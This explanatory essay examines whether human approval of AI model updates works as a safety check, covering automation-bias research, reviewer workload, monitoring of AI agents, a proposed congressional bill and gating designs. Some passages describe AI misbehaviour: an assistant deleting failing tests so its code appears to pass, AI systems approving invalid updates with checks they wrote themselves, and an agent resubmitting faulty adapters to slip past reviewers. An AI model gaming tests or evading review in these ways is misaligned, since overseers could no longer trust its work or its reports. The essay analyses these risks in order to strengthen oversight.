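A signed record can prove that an employee approved an update even if the employee knew nothing about it. Suppose the law requires a named person to approve every new checkpoint of the coding assistant. An engineer opens a page with a short summary and a list of passed tests, and clicks "approve" after ten seconds. The company has obeyed the law, but users are safer only if the engineer had a fair chance of noticing a fault and could have stopped the release. If the law accepts standing permission, the company can release a new checkpoint without anyone opening the page.

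### What studies of human oversight have found

Governments already require people to oversee many automated decisions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on algorithms such as the risk scores that judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. Canada, for instance, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Green found that these policies assume people can reliably oversee algorithms, which most research contradicts. He also argues that the policies cause harm, because human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame to a junior employee.

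*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one of the experiments behind this view, a 2019 study in which Green and Chen gave participants a defendant's case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity, because participants anchored on the number.

More recent experiments have had mixed results. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, and some then received an AI recommendation that contradicted it. The researchers counted a switch to a wrong recommendation as automation bias, or undue reliance on a machine's output. The rate was 9.0 per cent (143 cases) at West Point and 3.9 per cent (20 cases) among the public. This design measures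 only how often people follow bad advice, but an approver may be more likely to miss a problem that the software did not flag.

The effort of refusing an update can also weaken human approval as a check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. Refusing an update usually takes more work than accepting it, because the approver has to write an explanation and defend the delay. A company could reduce this difference by requiring a written reason for both decisions.

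Most routine updates are probably harmless, which makes the rare bad one harder to spot. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged the output of an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. It concludes that it is difficult to give such judges useful help.

The evidence is more encouraging for companies whose approvers are experts. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which experts did realistic work found much weaker bias or none.

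None of these experiments involved approving new weights. A judge with a risk score decides about one defendant, while the engineer decides about a version that will answer every user. Green's criticism covers only the judgements people make when an algorithm produces a particular decision. He recommends replacing these with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain approval after public review. An engineer who approves a checkpoint after weeks of testing does something fairly close to this. An engineer who has to approve one every five hours is more like the judge glancing at a score.

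### How much an approver can read

Suppose the coding assistant receives an update every five hours, as Cursor's Composer does, and each update draws on 50,000 transcripts. At one minute per transcript, reading them all takes

50,000 / 60 ≈ 833 hours

To finish before the next update, the company would need 167 people reading at all times, or 700 full-time employees working 40 hours a week. A minute is also very little time to review a session in which an agent edited 20 files.

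An engineer who reads for the whole five hours gets through 300 transcripts, or 0.6 per cent of them. Suppose that in one transcript out of 1,000, the assistant deletes a failing test so that its code appears to pass. The chance that the engineer's random sample contains at least one such case is

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26

Raising this to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 transcripts, or ten readers for each update. If readers recognise the trick only half the time, it takes about 6,000. A large company could afford this, but reading transcripts one at a time is a poor way to find some faults. For example, when Composer began asking too many clarifying questions, each question may have looked sensible by itself.

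An approver therefore has to rely heavily on automatic checks. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents illustrates the proportions, although it is used to detect bad behaviour at work, not to decide on updates. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the share of flagged transcripts at one or two in 1,000. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about one in every one or two million, selected almost entirely by software.

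Reading every flagged transcript for one minute would take about 1,667 hours a week, the work of 42 full-time employees. A company of Anthropic's size could probably have people read many more than 50 transcripts if it thought that was a good use of their time.

The approver also needs to know that the checks ran. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), a secondary account of an Anthropic risk report, describes a classifier that was supposed to catch biological risks in conversations with contractors who gave feedback on the models. From May 2025 to April 2026 it ran on none of these conversations, which numbered 133 million and involved about 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal testing had turned off the blocking and, by mistake, the log. Anthropic later had a Claude model scan the stored conversations, and staff who checked 62 of those it flagged found no misuse that gave an attacker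 practical help. During those months the log showed no alarms, just as it would have if the classifier had run and found nothing. A test report for an approver should therefore give the number of items each check examined as well as the number that failed.

### How much of AI development AI systems now do

The more work AI systems do, the more people have to review. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Tasks have also become longer, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, which gives a higher share, reports that human code review has become the company's bottleneck. If the code per reviewer doubles, either the queue grows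 or reviewers spend half as long on each change.

Anthropic also measures Claude's share of its research, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude had reached this level for 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the measured areas had reached AL5. Anthropic derived these figures from internal messages and documents, and it acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

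Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another internal experiment, in which Claude matched the researchers' judgement at difficult points in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has confirmed part of this after spending about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

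OpenAI says that in September 2026 it reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. So people still direct the work at both companies, but it is hard to tell from these measures how closely anyone checks the results.

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

In August 2026 George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman from California, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced a bill that would let federal evaluators ask about this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) concerns the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests advanced models before release. NIST could not sign such an agreement unless the developer undertook to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to research or build the model. The bill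 gives three examples of what NIST could request:

- a measure of AI use that the company already keeps
- an estimate of how much the AI did "without human review"
- a description of the method behind that estimate

The tests would also have to cover the model's ability to do AI research and development on its own, and NIST would have to track trends in such abilities.

Rep. George Whitesides argues in his office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that small faults can quickly grow into large security risks when machines train machines. The Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan's *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026) presents the bill as a way to track developments without new mandates. That is accurate, since a company that signs no testing agreement would have no obligations to NIST, and the bill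 does not require any review.

The bill does not define human review. Suppose AI systems prepared 1,000 changes to a company's training code. Engineers studied 200 of them, approved 500 after a few seconds each, and let software accept the other 300. The company could report that 30 per cent of the changes went in without human review, or 80 per cent if it didn't count the quick approvals as review. The description of the method is probably the most useful of the three disclosures, because evaluators could use it to tell which figure they had received. They would learn more if they also asked how long reviewers spent on each change and how often they rejected one.

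PRIA's tracking page for the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill as H.R. 10180 and records no votes. Like the Sanders-Casar bill, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### A gate between the proposal and the product

Zhou and colleagues, in their survey of self-evolving coding agents, write the decision on an update as a gate. In slightly simplified notation:

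z_next = Apply(z, u) if Gate(u; v, p, ρ) = 1

z_next = z otherwise

Here z is the product's lasting state and u is the proposed update. Apply installs the update, and Gate equals 1 if the company accepts it. If the company refuses, the product stays as it was. The decision depends on three inputs:

- v summarises the validation, meaning the evidence that the update helps beyond the cases that produced it.
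- p records provenance and authority, or where the update came from and who may change what everyone uses.
- ρ sets the scope, for example which users or code repositories may receive the update.

Zhou and colleagues wrote the formula for an agent's stored material, such as memories and skills, and for the software around the model. They found no coding product that publicly documents making lasting changes to its deployed weights based on work in a customer's repository. The formula can also describe weights, with the current checkpoint as z and a new adapter as u. For the coding assistant, v would include its scores on a test of malicious requests, p would identify the engineer or agent that proposed the adapter and the person entitled to accept it, and ρ might limit the adapter to 1 per cent of users.

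The gate can be a person, an automatic check, a company policy or a combination of these. A gate that accepts everything also fits the formula, so how well approval works as a check depends on how the company sets up the decision.

Whoever proposes an update must not also be able to approve it, so the assistant must have no access to the approver's key. People can have a conflict of interest too. An engineer who has spent three weeks on an update may be reluctant to reject it. The approver's refusal must also be final unless someone with more authority overrules it on the record, because doubts alone may not stop a launch. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite such doubts.

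Someone other than the proposer should write the tests. If the assistant wrongly believes that every year divisible by four is a leap year, it may write a calendar program with this mistake and a test that expects the same wrong answer for the year 2100, so the program passes. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which AI systems confidently approved invalid updates using checks they had written themselves, while external audits were more reliable. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) warns that if developers revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, each round may reinforce its blind spots.

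Outsiders can find mistakes that a company's own staff have missed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as negative, and that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk anyway. In November, METR concluded that a later public report understated how much Anthropic's development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish, and a critical review does not by itself stop a release.

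Staged release limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. If the assistant handles a million sessions a day and an update spoils one in 1,000, a full release causes 1,000 bad sessions on the first day. A release to 1 per cent of users causes about ten, which may be enough for someone to notice. But staged release is difficult when updates are frequent. If the company waits a day before full release, a five-hour training cycle produces nearly five more updates in the meantime. Cursor's method also needs user reactions to the newest checkpoint before it can train the next, and a trial with 1 per cent of users would collect them more slowly.

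The approver should know in advance how to restore the old version and what would be lost by doing so. Zhou and colleagues point out that restoring a checkpoint removes every change bundled into the newer one. If staff find a fault ten updates later, going back to the version before the fault also removes two days of improvements, perhaps including a security repair. Separate adapters can make it easier to remove only the faulty update if they do not depend on each other.

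A record of refusals prevents a proposer from simply trying again. Suppose reviewers catch a certain fault 70 per cent of the time, and after each refusal an agent submits a slightly different adapter with the same fault. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is

1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 0.66

A reviewer who can see earlier refusals and the reasons for them knows what to look for. The record could also help an inspector judge the approver, though an approver who has never refused an update may have received only good ones. To test whether the approver would notice a bad update, the company could occasionally submit checkpoints with known faults, without telling the approver, and count how many the approver catches.

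### The gates planned for Tantular Cyber

The loop that Ghifiardi and Rachman propose includes several of these safeguards. In their program, Tantular Cyber, fixed scanners find security flaws in code, and a small language model explains them in Indonesian. The loop would improve only the explanations. Its first four stages run automatically in an isolated research environment before the review board decides on release. No board member may be the only reviewer of their own research.

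Before the board considers any gain in quality, the candidate must pass seven hard gates. For example, it must not reveal any secrets the researchers planted in the test material, and the scanners' report must stay byte-for-byte identical. The independent evaluator fixes the remaining thresholds before seeing any results, so nobody can lower them to fit a promising candidate. The loop must also try simpler changes first. It may train a LoRA adapter only if better instructions and evidence for the model have proved insufficient, and edit weights directly only if this beats both an adapter and a new prompt on the same test items.

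Ghifiardi and Rachman have not yet evaluated this loop, but they published their evaluation plan in advance so that readers can compare it with the results. They have no fine-tuned version of the model. The first cycle will change only the model's instructions and the evidence it sees, so it will not show whether the gates work for new weights.

The researchers have, however, already used a simpler acceptance rule to reject a change. A shorter prompt appeared to raise the share of explanations that cited only the evidence shown to the model from 56 to 72 per cent. But the advice on repairing the flaw got worse in 12 paired cases and better in none, so the researchers rejected the prompt. They later found that some of the apparent gain came from explanations that cited nothing. Counting those as failures reduced the new figure to 65 per cent. An approver who saw only the rise to 72 per cent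 would probably have accepted the change. The researchers rejected it because of a rule they had written beforehand, so the case is better evidence for fixed criteria than for human judgement.

Tantular Cyber can also tolerate some mistakes by its approvers, because a bad model can make an explanation worse but cannot hide a flaw that the scanners found. A general coding assistant has no comparable protection.

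### What a limited approver still adds

An approver who misses most harmful updates still stops some. At one update every five hours, the company releases 1,752 updates a year. If 2 per cent of them, about 35, are harmful, an approver who catches 30 per cent of those stops about ten.

This assumes that everyone else stays as careful as before. Green warns that human oversight creates a false sense of security. If engineers test less thoroughly because somebody else signs off, and the harmful share rises to 3 per cent, there are about 53 harmful updates. The approver stops 16 and lets 37 through, slightly more than would get through with no approver and the earlier, more careful testing. A company that adds an approver should therefore keep its other checks as thorough as before and measure the share of faulty updates that reach the approver.

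Approval also has benefits that do not depend on the approver's skill. Waiting for approval gives other staff time to raise objections. After an accident, investigators can use the record of what the approver saw, and when, to tell whether the approver ignored a failed test or never received the result.

A court can also hold the approver liable, though not always fairly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called tracing, which requires a link between a system's behaviour and a person who understood it and could influence it. The engineer who pressed the button after ten seconds could influence the update but did not understand it. Holding that engineer solely liable would shift blame in the way Green describes, especially if the company allowed only ten seconds. It would be fairer to hold the company liable too, and to require an approver with enough time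 and seniority to refuse.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic has argued against requiring manual approval for every action an agent takes, because this creates friction without necessarily improving safety. The company sells such agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the volume of decisions supports it. Its research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. The objection is much weaker for weight updates, since even a five-hour cycle produces only about 150 a month.

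Lawmakers could make the approver's task easier by limiting how often a company may release new weights. The number of transcripts someone must read to find a fault depends on how common the fault is and hardly at all on how many there are in total. With one release a week, the 3,000 transcripts in the earlier example would take 50 hours to read, a little more than one employee's working week. With one release every five hours, the same check would need ten people reading at all times.
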